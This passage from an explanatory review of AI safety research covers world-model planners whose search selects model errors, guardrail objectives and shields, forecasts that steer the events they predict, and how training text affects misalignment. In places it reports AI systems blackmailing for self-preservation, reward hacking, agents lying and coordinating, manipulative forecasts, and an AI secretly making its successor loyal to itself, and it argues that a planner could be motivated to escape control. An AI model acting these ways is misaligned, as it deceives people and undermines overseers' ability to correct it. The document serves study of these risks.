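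The call for proposals offered £20 million, and ARIA chose eight projects with £22 million in funding. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and independent experts attack their work at the end of each cycle. These attacks test the assumptions as well as the code, which matters because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

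Ammann's May 2026 plan reports no completed demonstration of a gatekeeper for a physical system. The supply-chain team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses, and was working with companies to build and test products. Much of the other work was groundwork, including the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in June 2026. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* still listed one on supermartingale certificates as active.

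The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann wants to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The design for those systems is close to the one for the tank, with a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, and a single certificate covering all three.

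## Experiments with planners that search a learned world model

Guaranteed Safe AI can tolerate any amount of search because a separate program checks the chosen actions. LeCun's architecture has no such checker. Its safety comes from the objectives that the search minimizes, which the planner computes from a learned world model's predictions. The design therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that search does not mainly select the model's errors. Researchers have built small versions of these planners and begun to test the claim directly, with mixed results.

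### Safety through the objectives

In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) divides the system into modules. A perception module turns sensor readings into an abstract representation of the current state. The world model predicts the states that an imagined sequence of actions would lead to. A cost module scores those states, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. Another module stores past states, and a final one sets up the others for each task.

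The task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal, while guardrail objectives penalize danger in every state along the way. For predicted states *s*₁ to *s*_T, the planner minimizes

task cost(*s*_T) + guardrail cost(*s*₁) + … + guardrail cost(*s*_T).

LeCun describes the guardrail objectives as immutable. He notes that the procedure is identical to model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, takes the first one or two, observes the result and plans again.

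His preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns an image into a set of numbers, and a predictor network estimates the numbers for a later image instead of the image itself. The model can then ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

LeCun claims that guardrail objectives can make a planner "safe by construction". He contrasts this design with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued in April 2026 that almost no current AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous. His start-up, AMI Labs, had recently raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

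A planner applies the guardrail cost to every plan it considers, whereas a language model may fail to apply a rule it learned in training. But this ensures only that the *predicted* path has a low cost. A dangerous plan can pass because the model predicts a harmless state, or because the cost function gives a harmful state a low score. A cost is also weaker than a prohibition. The planner minimizes the total cost, so it will take a shortcut that lowers the task cost by 10 and raises the guardrail cost by 8.

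The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that LeCun's ideas for the fixed part of the cost function would probably produce an AI with a motive to escape human control and seek power. It adds that nobody yet knows how to write a cost function that would reliably keep a highly competent AI controllable. In his slides, LeCun proposes developing the objectives by trial and error in sandboxed systems, which he compares to making laws. That is reasonable for a robot that might break a cup, but less reassuring for a planner that can find harmful plans its designers never thought to test. LeCun also lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

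### One planning cycle

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a planner of this kind for a robot arm, though without guardrail objectives. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Researchers at Meta then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on 62 hours of robot recordings. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

In each cycle, the encoder turns a camera image into a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, and does the same with a photograph of the goal. The planner then proposes sequences of actions. Each action is seven numbers that specify changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. Starting from the current grid, the predictor computes the grid that would follow the first action, uses that grid to predict the next one, and continues to the end of the sequence. The planner searches for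 the sequence that minimizes the total absolute difference between the last predicted grid and the goal grid. The robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then takes a new image and begins again.

The search uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans, keeps the best ones and then samples near those. Suppose a gripper should move 6 cm to the right, and the planner ranks moves by the gripper's predicted distance from that point. The planner draws five moves from a bell curve centred on zero, for example −6, −2, 1, 4 and 9 cm. Their predicted distances are 12, 8, 5, 2 and 3 cm. The planner keeps the best two moves, 4 and 9, and centres a narrower bell curve on their mean, 6.5. After a few rounds, nearly all the samples are close to 6. Real planners do this for dozens of numbers at once, often with hundreds of samples in each round.

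Gradient-based search needs far fewer simulations. Because the world model is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a slight change to each action would change the predicted cost. If the cost is (*a* − 6)², its slope at *a* = 0 is −12. With a step size of 0.2, the planner moves from 0 to 2.4, then to 3.84 and 4.70. But the slope comes from the model, so the search also follows slopes that exist only because the model is wrong.

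V-JEPA 2-AC's planner limits the gripper to moving at most about 13 cm per action. This restricts each step but not where a series of steps may lead, which is the gap claim 2 is about.

### What the planners have achieved

V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robots in two laboratories without training on data from those robots. It always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% of attempts and the box in 65%. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generated images, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026).

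Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), moves the search into training. Its world model learns from recordings of the video game Minecraft, and a policy then practises inside the model by reinforcement learning. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without any practice in the game itself, a task that can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Claim 3 matters here as well, since training favours behaviour that scores well in the model. But the finished policy acts without comparing predicted outcomes, so LeCun's guardrail objectives would have to do their work during training. (MuZero, another game-playing system, does search when it acts, but its learned model predicts only what the search needs.)

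The largest JEPA planner of 2026 is RoboJEPA. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, including 6,692 hours with matching actions. The prediction error follows

*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*) + *E*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the error that remains however large *C* becomes, and the other letters are fitted constants. Lower prediction error went with more successful plans. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve tasks that involved handling objects. On the real robot, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying.

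This is good evidence that better prediction makes better plans, which is an assumption behind the designs with a strong world model. It is less informative about claim 3, because Zholus and colleagues kept each robot's search settings fixed, apart from the planning horizon, while they enlarged the model. They didn't test the effect of enlarging the search as well.

Other planners improved through their design. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) represents a scene as separate objects and solved 86.1% of 108 robot-arm problems, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports success rates of 82% to 100% on four standard simulated tasks. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) uses a much more limited search, picking the best of four action sequences from an already capable policy. This raised success by about 15%, less than fine-tuning the policy directly did.

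Most of these tasks are short. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) tested LeWorldModel (LeWM), a JEPA that learns directly from images, on tasks where a vehicle must reach the place shown in a goal image. It succeeded in at least 96.9% of trials when the goal was about a metre away, in 30% to 33% at 2.4 metres, and in at most 21% at 4 metres. The trials differed in more than distance, but they suggest that current planners have short horizons partly because their world models are weak. Better models may therefore lengthen those horizons, removing a limit that was not chosen as a safety measure.

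Imitation did worse on harder parking tasks. A large robot policy that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on demonstrations parked a car in every trial that repeated a training situation, but in only 15.6% of trials in new situations. Their planner succeeded in 75%, even without its safety checks. These results support LeCun's argument for planning, though his argument about safety needs more evidence.

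### How search finds the model's errors

Even a model without systematic bias tends to overrate the plan that a search selects, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. This effect alone grows slowly with the number of plans searched. In the earlier example of equally good plans with normally distributed errors, going from ten plans to a million raises the selected plan's expected error from about 1.5 to 4.9 standard deviations.

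CEM can make matters worse because its samples aren't independent, and the model tends to make similar errors on similar plans. If the planner selects a plan in an early round because the model overrates it, it draws the next round partly from similar plans and may find some that the model overrates even more. Replanning corrects some of the damage, because the next camera image shows where the robot really is. It also hides the problem from researchers who measure only whether the robot succeeds.

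### When more planning makes worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, looked at single searches instead. An adversarial example is an input optimized until a classifier gives a confident wrong answer. For instance, they optimized a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. They call a plan adversarial if the world model predicts that it will reach the goal but the plan fails when executed.

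Tian and colleagues tested three released world models, LeWM, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. DINO-WM predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder. The planners were the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages all the sampled plans and gives more weight to those with a lower predicted cost. CEM drew 300 plans in each of 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers executed the current plan in a simulator to see when the search found a working plan and when it lost one.

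The clearest failure was on Wall, a task in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM and CEM, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. CEM's final plans failed on 64 of the 122 problems it had solved in at least one round, an adversarial rate of 52%.

Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner had rates from 14% to 68%, and the other six from 0% to 8%. The table lists the seven, along with the effect of a remedy called the round-trip check.

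| Model and task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM, Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM, Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM, Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |

Tian and colleagues also measured how much of a plan's apparent advantage was real. They executed 50 candidate plans from the same round on Wall and compared predicted with true costs. In round 10, the true difference in cost between two plans was on average 85% of the predicted difference. By round 20 this had fallen to 44%, so the model's errors accounted for 56% of the apparent advantage. By then the search was choosing plans mainly for the model's errors, which claim 3 rules out.

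Much of the planner's failure on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions showed only one. The model learned both rates, and the planner exploited the contradiction with actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success to 82%. The highest adversarial rates therefore reflect a faulty dataset as well as the effects of search. But ordinary validation had missed the fault, and other large datasets probably contain unnoticed faults too. Tian and colleagues traced the cause only for Wall, so the failures on Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) and Reacher (moving a two-jointed arm to a target) need another explanation.

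A lower prediction error didn't always help either. Recalculating some of LeWM's internal statistics for another two-room task cut its validation error from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The increase is small, but it shows that average accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to what a search will find.

### Clipping and the round-trip check

One precaution is to clip the planner's actions to the range of the training data. On Wall, this reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% and success fell slightly. There, the planner had combined in-range actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly.

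Scores based on the predicted outcome did little better than chance at telling adversarial plans from working ones. The predicted final state usually looked as normal as a real one, because the planner had searched for actions that would produce that prediction.

The round-trip check instead compares the plan's actions with actions estimated from the states the world model predicts. A small network learns from real recordings to estimate the actions between two consecutive states. The world models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the network estimates only their sum. During planning, it estimates these sums from the predicted states. If five of the plan's actions add up to 4 but the network estimates 2, the mismatch is (4 − 2)² = 4. The planner averages the mismatches and adds the result to the cost with a suitable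 weight.

The check raised success in all seven combinations, and five of the gains were statistically significant. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the two cases where Tian and colleagues report it. The check did not significantly help the planners with low adversarial rates and sometimes seemed to hurt them. For example, on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, JEPA-WM's success fell from 67% to 52%.

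The check also adds a term to the objective that the planner minimizes, so a longer search might exploit it. When Tian and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall but rose from 79% to 82% on Cube. The check reduces exploitation, but it does not make the search safe at every strength.

### Gradient-based planning and the train-test gap

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with planners that follow gradients. Developers train a world model to predict the next state in recorded behaviour, then use it to optimize actions that may look nothing like that behaviour. To measure the effect, Agrawal and colleagues subtract the predicted distance to the goal from the distance left after the plan runs in a simulator. A large positive gap means the model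 overestimates how close the plan gets to the goal.

In a simulated maze, the gap grew as gradient-based search continued, but there was almost no gap with CEM. This is consistent with the results of Tian and colleagues, who also tested CEM with DINO-WM in the maze and found an adversarial rate of zero. CEM is reliable in that task, but this doesn't show that it is reliable in general.

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways to retrain DINO-WM. In online world modeling, they ran the gradient-based planner, executed its plans in the simulator and trained the model on the actual outcomes. In adversarial world modeling, which needs no simulator, they slightly changed the state and action in each recorded step in the direction that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original next state from the changed inputs. The table gives success rates over 50 trials,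 with replanning.

| Task | Gradient search, original model | After retraining on planned trajectories | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training let gradient-based search match or beat CEM on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues think it works by smoothing the predicted cost, so that the cost surface has fewer misleading slopes. Retraining on planned trajectories left that surface almost unchanged. They conclude that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning viable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one round of retraining on three simple tasks.

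The scores are for nearby goals. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on the whole PushT task. DINO-WM succeeded in 2.5% of trials, and the paper's own planner succeeded in 51.5%.

### Do the remedies work?

An ensemble consists of several models trained separately. The planner penalizes plans on which they disagree, since disagreement suggests that at least one prediction is unreliable. Tian and colleagues tested this on Wall with an ensemble of the released predictor and four retrained ones. Success rose from 39% to 61%, well short of the 76% with the round-trip check. Models trained on the same faulty recordings can agree on the same wrong prediction.

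A planner can penalize uncertainty or plan for the worst plausible outcome, and LeCun's slides allow for both. But in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he also suggests that a system unsure what an action will do should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He compares this to infants who throw toys from a highchair to watch them fall. This kind of curiosity improves the model, but it leads the system towards the actions that a cautious planner would avoid. Developers would need to decide where experiments are safe, because they can't determine that from the uncertainty estimate.

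Keeping a planner near the training data has had mixed results. Clipping removed some of the exploitation on Wall but none on Cube. Checking whether predicted states resemble the data fails because, as Tian and colleagues found, a planner can choose actions that the model wrongly predicts will lead to a normal-looking state. Staying near the data also gives up some of the benefit of planning, which is finding solutions that nobody has demonstrated.

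Retraining the world model on planned trajectories targets its errors directly. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) gives examples in which the environment's physics changed and a frozen model ranked the worse of two plans higher. Training the predictor during use corrected the ranking. However, updating the model can also create new weaknesses for the planner to exploit. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (2026) describes planners whose cost function depends only on the end of the plan. After the model has adapted to a change, these planners can leave the correction for that change to a later step. The robot executes only the first step before replanning, so it may never carry out the correction. The remedy was to plan with the frozen model and use the adapted one only to translate the chosen actions into commands.

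Retraining also weakens the separation between the world model and the planner, because the planner's choices now determine what the world model learns about. The training signal can still be pure prediction error, and Scientist AI's rules would allow data collected by the planner in a new training run. But the rules forbid choosing among models by the consequences of their outputs, and developers could easily do this by accident. For example, they might compare two models by measuring each one's error on the trajectories that its own planner produced. A model that leads its planner into simple, predictable situations would look more accurate, so developers would tend to choose it. Testing both models on the same fixed trajectories would avoid this.

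Retraining also cannot safely correct a world model's error about a dangerous plan unless developers can simulate the danger accurately. If they can, they already know much of what the model is missing.

### Guardrail objectives under search

Most of these experiments measured whether a planner reached its goal. A guardrail has to meet a harder standard, because it must work on the plans that the search prefers. Suppose 500 of 10,000 possible plans are dangerous and the guardrail detects 98% of them, which leaves ten dangerous plans among the remaining 9,510. A plan chosen at random from these would be dangerous about one time in a thousand. But if the ten dangerous plans are shortcuts with the lowest task costs, the planner will always choose one of them.

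Kim and colleagues came close to testing LeCun's proposal in simulations where cars and tractor-trailers had to park without hitting anything. In one version, a trained network used the predicted states to estimate how much room the vehicle would have, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with a predicted collision. This penalty is a guardrail cost, although it is learned. The vehicle still broke a safety rule in 36.5% of the car trials, 41.7% of the tractor-trailer trials and 12.5% of the trials with a car in a photorealistic car park.

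Kim and colleagues' full system, JEPA-Shield, treats safety as a condition a plan must meet. It converts the world model's predictions into physical positions and adds a margin for error. They set the margin with conformal prediction, comparing predictions with reality on 1,000 recorded trajectories and making the margin wide enough to cover the errors in 951 of them. The shield accepts the next part of a plan only if the vehicle could still stop safely afterwards, even if the predictions were off by the full margin. This is similar to keeping a fallback controller ready.

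JEPA-Shield broke no safety rule in 288 trials and parked successfully in 84.4%, 82.3% and 99.0% of trials in the three settings. With neither the shield nor the margin, the success rates were 75.0%, 60.4% and 84.4%, so the safety measures didn't reduce parking success. If the trials were a random sample of similar situations, zero violations in 288 trials would imply a true violation rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

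The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the experimental result. It ensures at least 95% safety for a plan executed without replanning, and only if the plan resembles the recorded trajectories. Kim and colleagues state that it doesn't cover all the candidates that the planner examines at once. A planner that searches for low costs may pick a candidate unlike the recorded trajectories, so model exploitation could violate the guarantee's assumption. The guarantee also assumes that the system has correctly recognized the obstacles in the image.

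Nath and colleagues tested a learned safety constraint with a gradient-based planner. A classifier checked the predicted states for rule violations, such as a robot lifting a cube above 9 cm. They compared planning without the constraint, with it, with an added requirement to stay near the training data, and with margins for errors in both the world model and the classifier. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot kept to the rule, out of about 35 per task.

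| Task | No constraint | Learned constraint | Constraint, staying near the data | All of these, with error margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 0% | 25% | 31% | 94% |
| Rope | 54% | 78% | 69% | 100% |

The constraint alone was enough for Reacher but failed in most of the Cube trials. Staying near the data made little difference, but the margins made a large one. Together with the parking results, this suggests that a guardrail based on predicted states needs an allowance for prediction error, which LeCun's basic formula doesn't include.

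Safety margins can't protect against a hazard that the world model's representation leaves out. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) shows that safety controllers can choose unsafe actions when the model's internal state lacks the information that the safety rule depends on. This is a particular concern for JEPAs, which are attractive because they discard detail. Training that rewards only predictability may cause them to discard a rare warning sign as noise.

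The rules in these studies concern positions, heights and angles, which a simulator can measure exactly. The studies don't test a guardrail against deception or financial damage, where the cost function would be in dispute. Neither Kim's team nor Nath's increased the amount of search while counting violations. Kim's planners examined between about 1,000 and 3,800 candidates per plan, a fixed number for each setting. No published experiment seems to vary this number to test a guardrail objective, although Tian's method would need only a small change to do so. Researchers could execute the plan after every round of search and count how often a plan that the model rates as safe breaks a rule.

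## Experiments on whether training for prediction creates an interest in outcomes

Unlike a planner, whose interest in outcomes comes from an objective that engineers chose, a predictor is supposed to have no such interest. According to claim 1, training for prediction won't create one. It might still arise through feedback from a forecast's effects, or because the predictor imitates the people who wrote its training text. Researchers have studied feedback mostly with mathematics and very small learners, and imitation with ordinary language models. No published experiment has used a predictor trained as Scientist AI requires, so the evidence about that design is indirect.

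### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability *p* that a bank will suffer a run, and worried readers withdraw their money, making the chance of a run 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The forecast is honest, meaning that it equals the chance it produces, only if *p* = 0.5.

The log score is the log loss with its sign reversed, so a score closer to zero is better. The honest forecast has an expected score of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Forecasting 0.9 raises the chance of a run to 0.82, and the expected score becomes

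0.82 × ln 0.9 + 0.18 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.50.

A predictor rewarded on its realized scores gains by frightening depositors into a bank run. A forecast of about 0.96 gets the highest score, but it produces a run only 87% of the time, so it is inaccurate as well as harmful. A forecast of 0.04 makes a run unlikely and scores just as well, because the reward favours certainty whether or not the bank survives.

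A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The log score is proper only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that this assumption was explicit in a 1956 paper on scoring rules.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that can influence the events they predict. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they found situations where the only honest forecast is not the best-scoring one. If the effect of forecasts on events is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. The possible error grows with the forecast's influence. For a yes-or-no question under the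 quadratic score, a common scoring rule, the error is at most half the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast. For example, if raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true chance by one, the best-scoring forecast can be off by up to five points.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule from Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as the designers like. Chan's earlier *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation, but only for particular forms of influence. To keep the error within one percentage point in the bank example, the more general rule would have to penalize a small mistake near 2/3 nearly 800 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2, so a model trained with it might become very accurate near 2/3 but inaccurate near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any rule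 with the same guarantee has similarly uneven penalties, and that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

### Retraining without the incentive

Changing the training procedure works better than changing the score. Developers can observe how often bank runs happen under the current forecast, treat that frequency as fixed and fit the next forecast to it. A forecast that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.82, 0.76 and 0.70 in the first three rounds and reaches 0.54 after ten. No step rewards the forecast for its effect on depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this procedure and a version of it that uses gradient descent both lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts under suitable conditions, as do prediction markets made up of small traders.

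Publishing an honest forecast can still cause harm. In the bank example, the chance of a bank run depends on the published forecast, and three forecasts (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9) match the chance that results from publishing them. Retraining that starts just below 0.6 ends at 0.1, while retraining that starts just above it ends at 0.9. An accident of initialization can therefore lead to a bank run, even though nothing in the procedure favors one. Scientist AI's rules permit something similar, because people may add a forecast's observed effects to later training data. Its guardrail would then have to detect that publishing a forecast of 0.9 is dangerous even though the forecast is correct.

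Another remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as what would happen under each of two treatments, but this creates a new incentive to misreport. Suppose the first treatment cures 50% of patients and the second 25%. If the predictor reports these rates, the hospital chooses the first treatment, and the predictor's expected log score is −0.69. If the predictor instead claims that the first cures only 20%, the hospital chooses the second, whose results are easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The false forecast is never tested, because no patient receives the first treatment.

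*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes rewarding each of two predictors with its own score minus the other's. In its example, a hospital uses their predictions to choose a treatment. Steering the hospital towards the treatment with the more predictable outcome would raise both scores equally, so neither predictor would gain from it. Hudson proved that the hospital can identify the treatment it most prefers under this rule, and that no symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum form can guarantee this. The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities.

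In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson deliberately let training reward forecasts for influencing which action was chosen. Ordinary training produced manipulative forecasts, while zero-sum training did not. One version of zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than retraining the model in a setting where its forecasts had no influence.

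### Learners that changed their own data

Hudson points out that even after developers remove influence from the training update, the incentive can return if they select among trained models by their results, or if a model internally searches for forecasts with high expected scores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had already tested selection with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), asking when a learner would start changing the data it received to make its task easier.

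In one prediction test, a learner repeatedly estimated two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best estimate of each was 0. But if the learner's estimate of the second number exceeded 0.5, the first number stopped varying in the next round and became trivial to predict. An estimate just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but lowered the error in the next.

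Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each update depended only on the current error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often learned to make the false estimate. The loss function was the same, but selection now favoured learners that had made their later predictions easier.

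A second test used a game in which a learner played against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but reduced the next round's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on immediate rewards should therefore defect. Learners trained with policy gradients defected until Krueger and colleagues added an outer training loop that selected for results over several rounds.

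Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop, cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its data consisted mostly of cooperation after cooperation, which earned 0, and defection after defection, which lost half a point. In these data cooperation looked at least as good as defection, although the learner was not rewarded for future outcomes and could not plan for them.

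As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each one left the environment it had improved to another learner. In both tests, this "context swapping" reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and changed both the audience and its interests faster. The audience usually shrank to a single type of reader. Krueger and colleagues built some change into the simulation, so it would have happened under any training method, but selection increased it. The increase appeared only among recommenders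 that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak learners could not exploit the incentive.

These results support Scientist AI's ban on choosing among predictors by how their released answers turned out. They also suggest that the ban must cover automated tuning as well as the loss function. The Q-learning failure doesn't directly apply to Scientist AI, because it required a learner whose own actions generated its data, and Scientist AI's data stay fixed during a run. Some of these learners had only one or two parameters, so the experiments show how an incentive can enter training but not how readily a large network would exploit it.

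### Forecasting with language models

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a language model learns to steer events with its forecasts. The usual training setup makes steering useless because the events have already happened. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that wrote several forecasts for questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using only information from before a cutoff date. The researchers ranked pairs of forecasts by how close they came to the known result, then trained the model to prefer the closer one.

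Training a model on past events doesn't determine how it will behave once traders read its forecasts. Hudson lists this as a separate risk, because a model might generalize from "make the forecast match the outcome" to "make the outcome match the forecast". Both rules lead to the same forecasts on resolved questions, where the outcomes are already fixed. They would lead to different forecasts in a simulated bank whose customers respond to what the model predicts, and such a simulation would take little work to build.

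Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), may also reward preparation for later tokens. The model reuses earlier calculations when it predicts later tokens, so errors on later tokens also affect how it learns to process earlier ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) reports that in Pythia, a model with 410 million parameters, the training signal from the immediate next token was consistently larger than the signal from later tokens. In GPT-2, adding zeros in front of numbers improved multiplication under ordinary training but worsened it when training blocked the signal from later tokens. The ordinary model probably used the extra positions to prepare its answer.

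Such preparation is not steering, because during pretraining the next word comes from a fixed text that the model's predictions cannot change. The result is therefore compatible with claim 1, though it shows that a network trained only to predict may do useful computation several steps before the prediction that depends on it.

### Bengio's account of goals learned by imitation

Even fixed data might give a model goals if the text expresses them. After a summer of serious incidents with AI agents, Bengio traced the misbehaviour to two stages of training in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026). The first is pretraining, where a model absorbs people's goals along with the text it imitates. The second is reinforcement learning, where the reward can come from correct answers, completed tasks or the approval of human raters, who can be flattered or deceived.

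Bengio attributes flattery mainly to training on approval, because pleasing answers often score better than true ones. Self-preservation could come from reward training, since staying in operation helps an agent achieve almost any rewarded goal, or from imitation, since it is a constant theme in human writing. *AI Safety* suggests that imitation may explain behaviour that doesn't help with the assigned task, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI.

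Bengio presents these as hypotheses. The incidents can't test them well, because the agents had gone through both stages and their developers didn't train matching agents on different text for comparison. Controlled training experiments can test them better.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in risky situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

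The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
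|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that extended to new situations, while the effect of the bad examples was small and did not extend to them. Random guessing would produce 50% misaligned choices, so the scores of 45% and 51% are weak evidence that the models had acquired a tendency to misbehave. The models may instead have mostly failed to tell the two actions apart. The drop from 45% to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary discussion of AI makes misaligned answers more likely.

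Tice and colleagues next trained all four models to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which counts against a simple rule that bad text produces bad behaviour. One possible explanation is that later training more easily suppresses a behaviour the model has already learned to represent.

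The study tests only part of Bengio's account. It varied the training text about AI but did not vary the human drives expressed in the rest of the text. It also used only one training run per condition and relied on short multiple-choice questions. An agent that answers such questions well might still behave badly during a long task.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar effect from later training. The documents discussed a model's tendency to earn rewards through shortcuts but contained no demonstrations. Training on them could make the model take more or fewer shortcuts. The researchers described the work as preliminary.

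### How rewards and text interact

Anthropic has used the same idea to explain why its model Claude 4 chose blackmail in a test scenario. According to The Next Web (2026), the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." Anthropic considered three explanations: rewards that accidentally encouraged blackmail, bad generalization from other training, and gaps in safety training where the model fell back on what it had learned from text. It concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples mattered far more than adding bad ones.

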